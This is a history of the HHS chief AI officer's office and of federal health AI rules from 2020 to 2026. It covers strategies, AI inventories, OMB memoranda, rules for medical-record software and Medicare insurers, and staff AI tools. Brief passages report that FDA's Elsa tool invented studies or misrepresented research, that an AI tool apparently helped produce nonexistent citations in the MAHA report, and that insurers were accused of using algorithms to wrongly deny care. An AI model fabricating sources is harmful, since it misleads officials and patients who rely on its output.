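# The HHS Office of the Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer and federal health AI governance, 2020 to 2026

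## The office's creation, first strategy and first inventories, 2020 to 2022

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is the cabinet department for public health, health care and social services. Since the winter of 2020 to 2021 it has had a chief artificial intelligence officer (CAIO), who is responsible for the department's own use of AI. The CAIO's office (OCAIO) writes the department's AI strategy, compiles a yearly public list of its AI uses and oversees its compliance with White House rules. The office started under the chief information officer (CIO), who runs the department's computing, data and cybersecurity. It moved to the health IT office in 2024 and back to the CIO in March 2026.

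### A department of divisions

HHS is a regulator, an insurer, a research funder and a user of AI. Its Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs and medical devices may be sold, and some AI software legally counts as a device. Its Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the insurance program for people who are over 65 or disabled, and oversees Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes. Its National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds medical research. By its own count, HHS runs more than 100 programs, and it gives out more grant money than any other federal agency.

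The department calls these agencies divisions. Operating divisions such as FDA, CMS and NIH run programs, while staff divisions serve the Secretary. The large operating divisions have their own legal powers and technology staff, which makes central control hard even for ordinary computing and also makes it hard to list every AI system in the department. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in a letter to the HHS CIO, *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations* (2025), that it had 82 open recommendations on computing at HHS, 49 of which concerned CIOs inside the divisions. GAO wanted HHS to give the department's CIO a place on the boards where divisions make their technology decisions, and to finish its inventories of telecommunications services and internet-connected devices.

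HHS governs the AI tools that its own staff build, buy and use. It also governs AI in the health sector, including in hospitals, insurance companies and medical products. The CAIO is responsible for the department's own AI. Legal authority over the health sector's AI belongs to the HHS divisions that regulate each part of it. The CAIO can advise those divisions but does not write their rules.

### Executive Order 13960 and the first chief AI officer

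Rules for the government's own AI come mostly from the White House. The president issues executive orders, which are written instructions to federal agencies. They do not bind private companies, and a later president can revoke them. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) then issues memoranda that turn these orders into detailed duties with deadlines. In November 2020, for example, OMB sent agencies a memorandum with ten principles for regulating AI in the private sector.

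Executive Order 13960 dealt with the government's own AI. President Donald Trump signed it on December 3, 2020, and the official text is the Federal Register's *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (2020). Under the order's nine principles, an agency's AI must be:

- lawful and respectful of the nation's values
- purposeful and performance-driven
- accurate, reliable and effective
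- safe, secure and resilient
- understandable
- responsible and traceable
- regularly monitored
- transparent
- accountable

Agencies also had to compile an inventory of their current and planned AI uses, update it every year and publish as much of it as they could. They could leave out classified and sensitive uses, and had to leave out research and development. Each agency had to name a responsible AI official and plan how to bring every AI application into line with the order or retire it. This planning requirement was the only part of the order that could lead an agency to retire a system already in use.

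The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance on buying and using AI by September 2021. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that OMB had produced only a draft by November 2023. The HHS office therefore had little to work from in its first three years beyond principles and an inventory template.

HHS created the post of CAIO before any president required one. The first holder, Oki Mek, was a career official who had been senior adviser to the CIO, Perryn Ashmore. Government Executive's biography, *Oki Mek*, dates his time in the job from December 14, 2020, eleven days after Trump signed the order. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, also gives December, citing Mek's LinkedIn profile. The other date given, January 15, 2021, comes from the press coverage. In Nextgov's *HHS Names First Ever Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2021), Ashmore confirmed by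 email that he had named Mek, and the reporter wrote that HHS had "recently" chosen him, so December is the better date for the appointment. Ashmore described the new job as CAIO "for the Office of the Chief Information Officer", a narrower title than chief AI officer of a whole department.

### The January 2021 strategy

Mek released the department's first AI strategy on LinkedIn on January 24, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS releases AI strategy, establishes AI council*. HHS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* (2021) is seven pages long and mainly about increasing the use of AI. HHS wanted its staff to become familiar with the technology and apply successful pilots to other tasks, and it wanted both to happen faster. The strategy set no numerical targets or deadlines.

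Four focus areas followed from this. HHS would train its workforce and build a culture that welcomed AI. It would encourage research and development with universities, companies and state and local governments. It would share tools and data across divisions to avoid duplicating work. It would also promote ethical and trustworthy AI by translating Executive Order 13960 into its own principles.

A new AI Council was responsible for carrying out the strategy. The Council was to set the department's AI priorities, oversee the strategy and align HHS with White House guidance. It was also to write the performance plans, timelines and indicators that the strategy lacked, and to report on progress every year to the Secretary and the HHS Management Council. HHS also planned a Community of Practice under the Council, open to data scientists, programmers, health scientists and program managers at every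 level. Members would share lessons and tools and advise one another on expanding pilots, and they could join work groups that the Council set up.

The strategy left decisions about risk with the divisions, which would continue to "manage and oversee critical AI activities within their respective domains". HHS counted evaluating AI uses, mitigating risk and writing regulations among those activities. The Council could coordinate, but it had no stated power to stop a project. Its strongest means of influence was its yearly report to the Secretary, who, unlike the Council, can give orders to a division. The strategy does not mention the CAIO.

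### The Trustworthy AI Playbook

Mek's office had a more definite role by September 2021, when it issued HHS's *Trustworthy AI (TAI) Playbook*, a guide for division leaders and project managers. Eleven people from seven divisions helped with it, none from NIH. The office also took on the AI inventory, which the strategy had listed as one of the Council's jobs.

The Playbook condenses the executive order's nine principles into six, and HHS cited a framework by the consulting firm Deloitte for them. AI should be fair and impartial, transparent and explainable, responsible and accountable, safe and secure, respectful of privacy, and robust and reliable. HHS gave fairness and privacy more prominence than the White House had by naming them as principles. It placed fairness under the order's "lawful and respectful" principle and privacy under its security principle.

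HHS then applied the six principles to four phases in the life of an AI system, each with its own review:

- Initiation and concept: managers decide whether AI suits the problem, and a Business Case Review approves the project, approves it with conditions or declines it.
- Research and design: the team settles requirements and chooses algorithms, and an Initial Risk Review sets the conditions for testing.
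- Develop, train and deploy: the team builds and tests the model, and a Risk Validation Review confirms that it has met those conditions.
- Operate and maintain: the team monitors and retrains the model, and a Routine Review looks for unexpected shifts.

The Playbook repeatedly uses the example of a model that treats health care spending as a proxy for health care need. HHS warned that Black patients tend to spend less than white patients with the same level of need, so a model that predicts spending will underestimate how much care Black patients require.

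As a hypothetical example of how this happens, suppose a health program has 100 Black and 100 white patients, with ten from each group at every level of need from 1 to 10. White patients spend $1,000 a year for each point of need and Black patients $800. The program offers extra nursing help to every patient whose predicted spending is $7,000 or more.

| Level of need | Spending, white patients | Spending, Black patients | Who gets help |
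|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10,000 | $8,000 | Both groups |
| 9 | $9,000 | $7,200 | Both groups |
| 8 | $8,000 | $6,400 | White patients only |
| 7 | $7,000 | $5,600 | White patients only |
| 6 | $6,000 | $4,800 | Neither group |

The program helps 40 white patients and 20 Black patients. If it gave those 60 places to the patients with the greatest need, everyone at level 8 or above would get one, 30 from each group. Instead, ten white patients at level 7 get places while ten Black patients at level 8 do not. The model still predicts spending perfectly, so a team that tested only its accuracy would approve it.

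The Playbook gives managers a chance to catch the error in every phase. At the concept stage, they should ask what the model will predict, whether that quantity correlates with a protected characteristic such as race, and whether the results will influence where resources go. Honest answers would stop the spending model before anyone built it. However, the checklist for the Business Case Review covers inputs, costs and affected groups but not the predicted quantity, so a manager who used only the checklist could miss the problem. During design, the team should look for a mismatch between the ideal target and the actual one. The error here is such a mismatch, because the model predicts spending when the ideal target is need.

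The later checks are less certain. The team should apply fairness metrics before deployment, but the result depends on which metric it picks. It misses the gap if it compares predicted with actual spending in each group, but finds it at levels 7 and 8 if it compares Black and white patients at the same level of need. Routine reviews after deployment also work only if someone has measured need separately, for instance from diagnoses or test results.

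These checks were voluntary. HHS wrote that the Playbook was not "a formal policy or standard" and offered it as a framework for future policies. It "encouraged" divisions to assess their existing AI against the principles. The Playbook gives even less guidance on AI in the health sector, with one page of questions for divisions considering regulation and sample measures such as bias reviews, disclosure requirements and minimum performance thresholds. OCAIO had no say over the content of regulation, but HHS recommended that divisions tell the office about their regulatory priorities to help it communicate with the White House and Congress.

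### The first inventories and GAO's audit

The inventory was a firmer duty because the executive order itself required it. By GAO's count, HHS reported 87 AI uses for fiscal year 2022, out of 1,241 across 20 agencies. Only NASA (390), the Department of Commerce (285) and the Department of Energy (117) reported more.

For each use, the template required a name and office, a contact, a summary, a stage of development and a note on whether the public could see the entry. GAO found that HHS had left out some of the required information, described some stages of development in terms that were not among the template's choices, and included research and development projects, which did not belong in the inventory. Fifteen of the 20 inventories had gaps or errors. The stage of development matters because without it readers cannot tell whether a tool is already in use or has yet to be built.

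GAO's complaint about research projects is the weakest of the three. The Department of Veterans Affairs objected to the same criticism, pointing out that the government's instructions allowed research entries if the work had produced something for the agency, such as a paper or a deployable tool. GAO amended its findings on that department in response, but HHS did not contest the criticism.

More seriously, HHS was one of eight agencies with no plan to bring its AI applications into line with Executive Order 13960 or retire them. More than a year after the August 2022 deadline, it told GAO that this work was planned or under way. HHS did better on regulation. Six agencies reported having authority over AI applications outside government, and only HHS and the Department of Justice had produced the plan OMB wanted from them.

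In December 2023, GAO recommended that HHS write the missing plan (Recommendation 14) and complete and correct its inventory (Recommendation 15). HHS agreed with both recommendations. By July 2024, several other departments had sent GAO their plans and target dates, but GAO had received no updates from HHS. Both recommendations were still open in GAO's letter of September 2025 and on its website in April 2026, meaning that GAO had not confirmed a remedy. The open status does not show whether later inventories have the same faults, because GAO's published notes on HHS describe no new check of the inventory.

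The inventory grew from 163 uses in 2023 to 271 in 2024, according to Steven Posnack, an HHS official quoted in Government Executive (2025). Its earlier growth rate is unclear. FedScoop reported that the list more than tripled in 2023, but to reach 163 it would have had to start at 54 or fewer, and GAO had counted 87. GAO included everything that agencies sent to OMB, even entries they withheld from the public, so FedScoop may have started from a shorter public list.

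Mek left HHS on February 26, 2022, before the audit and after little more than a year as CAIO, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS taps new CIO as AI chief departs*. A new CIO, Karl Mathias, was due to start on March 14, the eighth person in that job in seven years. Greg Singleton became the second CAIO. MeriTalk reported that he had advised the CIO since January 2021, had managed many of the department's main data systems for the COVID-19 response, and before that had directed its cybersecurity center for the health sector. Like Mek, he came from the CIO's staff, and the CIO kept the formal authority. In September 2023, GAO listed the CIO as HHS's responsible AI official under Executive Order 13960.

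## New rules for health care AI and a move to the health IT office, 2023 to January 2025

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Trump's 2020 order had dealt only with the government's own AI, while Biden's also covered AI in the private sector. According to the text in the Federal Register (2023), HHS had to:

- set up an AI task force within 90 days, which then had a year to write a strategic plan for AI in health and human services
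- develop a strategy within 180 days for judging the quality of health AI, both before and after it reaches the market
- consider within 180 days how to help health care providers follow anti-discrimination law when they use AI
- start a safety program within a year to track clinical errors that result from AI
- develop a strategy within a year for regulating AI in drug development

Biden left HHS to decide whether any of this should lead to regulation. HHS could make binding rules for private companies only under existing laws, and its divisions were already using such laws. Their three main rules on health AI in this period covered medical-record software, discrimination and Medicare insurers, and all three were under way before Biden signed the order.

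### OMB's memorandum and a new acting CAIO

Biden also told OMB to issue guidance on the government's own use of AI, and OMB director Shalanda Young did so in March 2024 with M-24-10. This memorandum, titled *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), required every agency to name a CAIO within 60 days. In large departments, the CAIO had to belong to the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the civil service, or hold an equivalent rank. The CAIO would advise the head of the agency, keep the AI inventory, write an AI strategy and oversee compliance with the memorandum.

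HHS replaced Greg Singleton as CAIO around the May deadline. Madison Alder reported in FedScoop's *HHS names acting chief AI officer as it searches for permanent official* that a spokesperson mentioned OMB's requirement for an executive-level CAIO when confirming the change. Micky Tripathi, who already co-chaired the new AI task force, became acting CAIO. He remained head of ONC, the HHS office that certifies medical-record software.

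M-24-10 defined two labels for risky government AI. AI is rights-impacting if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's civil rights, opportunities or access to essential services. It is safety-impacting if its output could significantly affect things such as human life, the environment or critical infrastructure. A model that chose patients for treatment at NIH's research hospital might carry both labels. In April, HHS (2024) published a plan that applied the labels to AI that state, local and tribal governments use to run public benefits.

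M-24-10 required agencies to apply minimum safeguards to any AI with either label by December 1, 2024, or stop using it. Executive Order 13960 had only required a plan for noncompliant AI. Agencies now had to assess the AI's likely impact, test it in realistic conditions, arrange an independent review, monitor it and train its operators. For rights-impacting AI, they also had to look for unfair effects on particular groups, tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them and offer an appeal to a human where practicable. The CAIO could waive individual safeguards for a particular system.

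The CAIO also represented HHS on the Chief AI Officers Council, an interagency body under OMB's director. The Council coordinated the government's own use of AI and did not regulate hospitals or insurers.

### The 2024 reorganization and compliance plan

In July 2024, HHS moved the CAIO's office out of the administrative branch, where the CIO worked, and into ONC. HHS also renamed ONC as ASTP/ONC and revived the post of chief technology officer to oversee the CAIO and the chief data officer (Federal Register, 2024). HHS said in its announcement, reprinted by the trade magazine MLO as *HHS reorganizes technology, cybersecurity, data, and artificial intelligence strategy and policy functions* (2024), that three parts of the department had shared responsibility for technology policy and that it wanted to consolidate that responsibility. In GovCIO Media's *HHS Reorganization Focuses on More Strategic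 Thinking About AI, Tech and Data*, Tripathi added that the change would let HHS focus more on its internal uses of AI.

HHS gave the CAIO five duties. Four mainly concerned the department's own policy, safeguards, tools and staff, and the other was to "coordinate" its approach to AI in the health sector. The CAIO now worked in ASTP/ONC, but had no authority over the separate offices there that regulated medical-record software by writing rules and running the certification program. HHS reversed the reorganization in 2026.

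Tripathi said in FedScoop's *Staffing, AI policy top of mind for HHS’s new technology-focused assistant secretary* that filling the new posts was "job one". He was still acting CAIO in October. HHS then appointed Meghan Dierks, who, unlike Mek and Singleton, came from outside the department. She was a physician and had been on the Harvard Medical School faculty since 2001. According to OrangeSlices AI's *HHS names Dr. Meghan M. Dierks as Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer*, she had previously been chief data officer at Komodo Health, a health data company.

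Before Dierks arrived, Tripathi's staff had written HHS's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024). Each division had to name a senior liaison for AI. The Deputy Secretary chaired a new AI Governance Board, with the acting CAIO as co-chair. The board had met once, in May. These arrangements gave the CAIO a more direct link to the department's leadership than the 2021 strategy had, and a deadline to enforce.

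In September, less than three months before the deadline, OCAIO was still developing criteria for deciding which systems were rights-impacting or safety-impacting. It planned to write its procedures for waivers and safeguards during the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, so divisions might have to comply before they had full instructions. OCAIO also expected to rely on vendors to supply documents and test results voluntarily. The privacy advocacy group EPIC criticized plans across the government in *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*.

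### Disclosure rules for medical-record software

ONC's rule *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024), better known as HTI-1, binds companies that develop certified medical-record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to the law firm Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Medicare can pay hospitals less if they do not use certified software, so developers have a strong reason to stay in the program. ONC enforces the rule with the help of private certifiers and can withdraw a product's certification.

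HTI-1 covers decision support interventions, meaning software in a medical-record system that uses patient data to advise clinicians. These include predictive models, which learn patterns from training data. The law firm DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) notes that the definition of a predictive model does not depend on the model's risk or intended use. It can therefore cover a model that predicts missed appointments as well as one that predicts heart attacks.

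Developers must give users a plain-language description of the "source attributes" of each predictive model they supply, including how it works, how the developer built it and how well it performs. They had until December 31, 2024, to comply, according to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health IT association.

Suppose a developer supplies a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The source attributes fall into nine categories, and the developer's disclosure might look like this, with invented figures:

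| Category | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Details and output | The developer's name and source of funding; the model gives each patient's chance of sepsis within six hours |
| Purpose | To prompt staff to examine adult inpatients sooner, not to make a diagnosis |
| Uses to avoid | Children and patients in intensive care |
| Development and inputs | Training data came from 200,000 admissions at four city hospitals; inputs include age, temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results, but not race |
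| Fairness in development | The developer compared errors by race, sex and age |
| External validation | A university tested the model on 10,000 admissions at two other hospitals |
| Performance | The model caught 420 of 600 sepsis cases and raised 780 false alarms; it caught 300 of 400 cases among white patients and 120 of 200 among Black patients |
| Maintenance | The hospital should compare alerts with diagnoses every month |
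| Updates | The developer rechecks accuracy and fairness every year |

A hospital could learn from this disclosure that about two in three alerts are false and that the model misses 40% of sepsis cases among Black patients, compared with 25% among white patients. HTI-1 would still allow the developer to sell the model, because ONC set no minimum for accuracy or fairness. The disclosure therefore protects patients only if someone at the hospital reads it and acts on it. Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability Focuses on AI* explains that the developer may also mark certain attributes as unavailable, including the results of external tests.

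Developers objected that ONC's draft also covered other companies' models that connected to their software. ONC narrowed the final rule to models that developers supply themselves, so a hospital may learn much less about a model it buys elsewhere. Developers also wanted more time. ONC kept the 2024 deadline but, as HIMSS noted, delayed other certification requirements so that developers could concentrate on this one. Developers were also concerned about trade secrets. Under the final rule, they show the source attributes to the software's users and publish only a summary of how they manage risk.

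### Discrimination through decision support tools

A civil rights rule applies to the hospitals and insurers that use these models. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. HHS's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024) applied this ban to "patient care decision support tools". The rule binds the Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplaces, HHS's own health programs, and hospitals, doctors and insurers that receive federal funds, and HHS's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) enforces it.

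The rule covers these tools whether or not they use AI. They include paper flowcharts and formulas, as well as software for prior authorization, in which an insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. The rule does not cover scheduling, billing or staffing software unless it affects clinical decisions.

The general ban took effect on July 5, 2024. By May 1, 2025, organizations also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of the six protected characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool. One of OCR's examples was a kidney function formula that adjusts for race, which required Black patients to have more advanced kidney failure than other patients to qualify for the same care. A hospital could comply by switching to a newer formula that leaves race out.

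A hospital using the hypothetical sepsis model would have to identify it because age is an input, but could justify using age on clinical grounds. The larger problem is the gap between Black and white patients. Because race is not an input, the duty to identify tools would not by itself reveal that gap. The general ban on discrimination still applies, and OCR expects hospitals to investigate when they know or should know that a tool could discriminate. A hospital that had received the developer's figures under HTI-1 would find it hard to claim that it did not know.

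The same limit applies to the Playbook's example of a model that predicts spending. OCR does not require organizations to find every tool that uses indirect measures of race, because there are too many possible measures. It only urges caution with tools known to use them. A hospital could therefore search diligently for tools that use race as an input and still miss the spending model.

Health care providers objected that they did not design most of their tools, could not audit them all and should not be liable for discrimination they were unaware of. Some wanted developers to share the liability, and others asked for legal protection if they used a tool as its developer intended. OCR replied that each organization is responsible for its own use of a tool, whatever the developer's liability. But it required only "reasonable efforts" and did not make hospitals obtain training data. In judging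 those efforts, OCR may consider an organization's size and resources, whether it used the tool as intended, what the developer told it and whether it has a process for evaluating tools.

Other commenters wanted hospitals to tell patients which tools they use. OCR declined to require this because of the cost and because hospitals change their tools often. Without disclosure, complaints are less likely, since patients may not know that a tool influenced their care. Still, OCR has changed practice through individual cases before. During the COVID-19 pandemic, its enforcement led six states to revise their guidelines for rationing hospital care.

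### Algorithms in Medicare Advantage denials

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to traditional Medicare. The government pays insurers a set amount for each member, so they have a financial reason to limit care. Several lawsuits accused insurers of using algorithms to wrongly deny coverage, and in November 2023 members of the House of Representatives urged CMS to examine the practice, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *CMS confirms Medicare Advantage organizations may use AI in making coverage* (2024).

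CMS (2023) had already finalized a rule in April 2023 for Medicare Advantage coverage beginning January 1, 2024. Insurers must follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria and base each decision on the patient's medical history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. They may add their own criteria only where Medicare's are incomplete, and must publish those criteria and the supporting evidence. CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), issued that February, explains how these requirements apply to AI.

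Under CMS rules, an insurer may use an algorithm's prediction of how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility as a guide, but it may not end coverage on that basis alone. It can end coverage only if a reassessment finds that the patient no longer needs that level of care. If the patient appeals, the insurer must prove that its decision was correct. CMS also barred insurers from denying a hospital admission based on an algorithm alone and from using AI to change their published criteria over time. It told them to check tools for bias before using them.

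Insurers had argued that they needed their own criteria to prevent unnecessary care. CMS allowed these where Medicare's rules had gaps, but refused to let insurers override Medicare's established criteria or put their own behind a paywall. The American Hospital Association (AHA), the hospitals' trade association, pressed CMS to enforce the rule rigorously.

CMS audits insurers and can fine them or stop them from enrolling new members. Violations may still be hard to prove, because insurers are allowed to use a prediction as long as it is not the only basis for a denial. If an employee approves every prediction after a quick glance, an auditor would have to show that nobody had really considered the patient's circumstances.

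### What the CAIO could control

The CAIO had no authority over these three rules. ONC, OCR and CMS wrote and enforced them under existing laws, and Young's memo M-24-10 explicitly excluded the regulation of AI outside government. Tripathi was responsible for HTI-1 as head of ONC, but ONC had issued it months before he became acting CAIO. Dierks did not gain authority over the rules when she became CAIO.

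The CAIO did have authority over similar tools when HHS itself used them. If NIH's hospital used the sepsis model, for example, the CAIO could require the M-24-10 safeguards and decide whether to waive any of them.

HHS also tried voluntary measures. In December 2023, 28 health care providers and insurers promised to use AI responsibly and to tell people when they were reading AI-generated content that no human had reviewed. HHS cited these commitments in its Section 1557 rule as part of its response to algorithmic bias, but they were not enforceable.

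Under Biden, HHS gave no official role to the proposed assurance laboratories, private centers that would have tested health AI for developers and hospitals. Their main supporter was the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. Tripathi had also co-written a 2023 article in favor of the laboratories. Republican members of Congress worried that large companies would end up judging their smaller competitors. Tripathi gave up his nonvoting seat on the coalition's board in 2024, and HealthLeaders suggested that HHS might be distancing itself from the industry. Trump's health officials later opposed the coalition.

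In October 2023, HHS also issued guidance recommending that suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders and customers. Someone could use synthetic DNA to build a dangerous virus, possibly with AI's help. In 2024, the White House issued a framework directing federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screened. In May 2025, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework.

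### The strategic plan and the end of Biden's order

HHS released the task force's strategic plan on January 10, 2025. It covered medical research, medical products, health care, human services and public health, as well as cybersecurity and the department's own operations. HHS wanted to encourage innovation, make AI trustworthy, widen access to it and train workers to use it. Tripathi had described one obstacle in Government Executive's *HHS looks to balance use of clinical data in AI*. He said that people with little or no insurance get less care and that models will pick up that bias from the data.

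Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, ten days after HHS released the plan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care*. He then ordered a review of every policy and regulation that agencies had adopted under it (Federal Register, 2025). The plan no longer had an executive order behind it, but the three HHS rules stayed in force because they were based on health care laws. M-24-10 also had a basis in law and remained in place until OMB replaced it in April 2025.

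## Staff AI tools, the 2025 inventory and the return to the CIO, 2025 to 2026

On April 3, 2025, OMB replaced memorandum M-24-10 with M-25-21 and told agencies to adopt AI faster. OMB kept the CAIOs, the inventories and the safeguards for risky AI, but merged the rights-impacting and safety-impacting labels into one, high-impact AI. Like the earlier labels, the new label applied to AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

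OMB presumed that some kinds of AI were high-impact, including medical devices, biometric identification and uses in critical infrastructure. An agency could decide that a tool did not meet the definition, but had to track those decisions. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* lists safeguards that were mostly already in M-24-10, including testing before deployment, monitoring and a chance to appeal.

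### The compliance plan and the December 2025 strategy

Under HHS's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), Deputy Secretary Jim O'Neill led an AI Governance Board that would meet at least twice a year and oversee all major AI decisions. The acting CAIO could waive safeguards for a high-impact tool, pause the tool until it complied, or halt it entirely. Divisions had until April 3, 2026, to apply the safeguards, after which they had to stop using any high-impact tool that did not comply.

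When HHS issued the plan in September 2025, it had not yet written the procedures. It expected to work on its waiver process and its criteria for identifying high-impact AI through fiscal year 2026, which ended almost six months after the deadline. HHS had been in much the same position before the 2024 deadline. It again planned to ask vendors to supply documents and test results voluntarily. It was also reviewing its computing policies to remove "burdensome and unmandated directives".

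The department's new AI strategy followed in December 2025. It had five parts:

- governance and risk management
- computing power, data and models that all divisions could share
- staff training and less administrative work
- health research that other scientists can reproduce
- modern health care and public health services

In 2021, HHS had left decisions about risk to its divisions, but it now blamed "federated governance" for duplicated work and poor sharing, and wanted the divisions to act as "OneHHS". It suggested ways to measure progress, such as the percentage of high-impact uses with completed assessments and independent reviews. That percentage depends heavily on how many uses are labeled high-impact. HHS later reported only two, so it could reach 100% by completing assessments and reviews for those two.

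### New CAIOs and the return to the CIO

In April 2025, news outlets reported that HHS had chosen Peter Bowman-Davis as acting CAIO. By September, Clark Minor, the CIO, was also acting CAIO. According to FedScoop's *Clark Minor out as Health and Human Services’ IT chief*, Minor had joined HHS that February after more than a decade at Palantir, a data company and major federal contractor.

In March 2026, HHS moved the CAIO, the chief technology officer and the chief data officer from the health IT office back to the CIO. The health IT office became ONC again and kept its work on medical-record software. Minor said the change would let HHS build shared systems faster and protect them better. An anonymous HHS official, quoted in Federal News Network's *HHS CIO regains authority in latest reorganization*, called it "dumb" to have put internal operations in an office that deals with the health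 sector.

The move may not have given the CAIO more power over the divisions. In 2014, HHS leaders told OMB that giving the department's CIO control of every technology project would not work, according to Federal News Network. Minor was the tenth CIO in nine years, and he no longer held the title by late July 2026. An HHS source told FedScoop that he had given notice and was staying on as an adviser.

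On July 28, HHS's *OCIO Leadership* page listed Arman Sharma as deputy CAIO but named no CAIO. By November 12, David Hong was both acting CIO and acting CAIO, according to FedScoop's *Patrick Newbold to depart as top CMS tech official* (2026). Hong had been chief data and AI officer for the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office. Like Minor, he was responsible for spreading AI through HHS and for deciding whether risky tools could keep running.

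### False citations in the MAHA report

HHS Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. chaired the Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission, which published a report on childhood chronic disease in May 2025. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the studies cited in the report did not appear to exist. Epidemiologist Katherine Keyes said she had not written a paper the commission attributed to her. The White House blamed "formatting issues", and the government issued a corrected version.

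The false citations are well established and show that nobody checked the references properly before publication. The role of AI is less certain. The Washington Post found that some of the web addresses in the references contained a marker that OpenAI's software adds to citations. This is strong evidence that someone used an OpenAI tool to compile at least part of the list, but it does not identify the person or prove that the tool invented the seven studies. A person could have made some of the mistakes, although citing plausible studies that do not exist is a typical chatbot error.

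### ChatGPT, Elsa and the 2026 pilots

HHS gave all its employees access to ChatGPT in September 2025. It told them, in an email that 404 Media obtained, not to enter sensitive personal information, such as Social Security numbers, or confidential commercial information. The restriction on commercial information matters most at FDA, where companies' applications contain trade secrets.

FDA had launched its own tool, Elsa, in June 2025. Elsa originally ran on Anthropic's Claude model, and staff could use it to summarize documents and help with reviews. In July, three FDA employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented research. FDA's head of AI acknowledged it could make such errors, and Commissioner Marty Makary said staff did not have to use it.

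Another FDA employee was much more positive in NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*, saying that nothing else available matched Claude for serious scientific work and that colleagues had spent a year learning to use it. These accounts can all be true, because a tool can save an expert time and still invent a source. But they come from a few anonymous employees and do not show how often Elsa made mistakes or whether it sped up drug reviews.

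The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported a more precise result for Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches for information and writes reports. In an internal study, 94% of prompts produced "successful, high-quality reports", most within 30 minutes, according to FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’*. The result is encouraging, but CDC was assessing its own pilot, and the result does not show whether the reports led to better decisions.

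CMS often pointed out that about 80% of its staff used AI tools, including its own CMS Chat. In September 2026 its CIO, Patrick Newbold, said the agency would focus on outcomes instead of usage.

In June 2026, HHS asked companies to bid for pilots of more advanced tools, including AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision. Each pilot would give up to 1,000 "power users" unlimited access for a fixed price, and HHS could expand the pilot to 10,000 users. Washington Technology's *HHS to pit AI vendors against each other in parallel pilots* (2026) reported that HHS would run pilots with several vendors at once and develop a common unit for comparing AI usage.

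HHS wanted to learn which tasks the tools helped with and what security and administrative controls they needed, according to Nextgov/FCW's *HHS issues call for AI to support its ‘power users’* (2026). It planned to use the results before signing larger contracts. Robles (2026) reported in *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website* that HHS was also testing AI on public-records requests by the end of November.

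### The withdrawal and return of Claude

HHS gave all its staff access to Claude in December 2025, after Anthropic offered it to federal agencies for $1 a year. Anthropic then disagreed with the Defense Department, which wanted to use its models without restrictions, while the company objected to their use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*).

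HHS cut off its main Claude service the following Monday, March 2, although Trump had given agencies six months to phase out Anthropic's products. The CIO's office told employees to switch to other approved tools, and ChatGPT and Google's Gemini remained available. FDA staff could still use Claude through Elsa for the time being, but the agency announced that Gemini would become Elsa's main model.

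A federal court in California then paused Trump's order on March 26. HHS was one of 17 agencies that had to comply with the ruling, according to the law firm Kilpatrick's *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding “Supply Chain Risk” Designation*. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates technology deals for federal agencies, restored Anthropic's products to its own services. On April 6, the government told the court that agencies had restored access, Mondaq reported.

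In October, HHS announced that it intended to give Anthropic a temporary contract without competitive bidding. The company's discounted deal with the government was due to end on October 31, and HHS wanted to keep Claude while it prepared a competition for longer contracts. The reports of withdrawal and renewal describe different stages of the same dispute. HHS had removed Claude in March and regained access in April because of the court's ruling.

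HHS argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting, summarization and data analysis. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, said in FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) that these were fairly general chatbot services. She thought HHS was admitting that it had become dependent on one vendor. HHS had told staff in March to move their work to other tools, which supports her view. HHS's argument works only because it defined the need as continuing its existing Claude service.

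### What the 2025 inventory contains

HHS reported 447 uses of AI for 2025, up 65% from 271 in 2024, when it already had more than any other agency. Over half of the 2025 uses were still in pilots or earlier stages, so the total shows how widely HHS was trying AI but overstates how much its programs relied on it.

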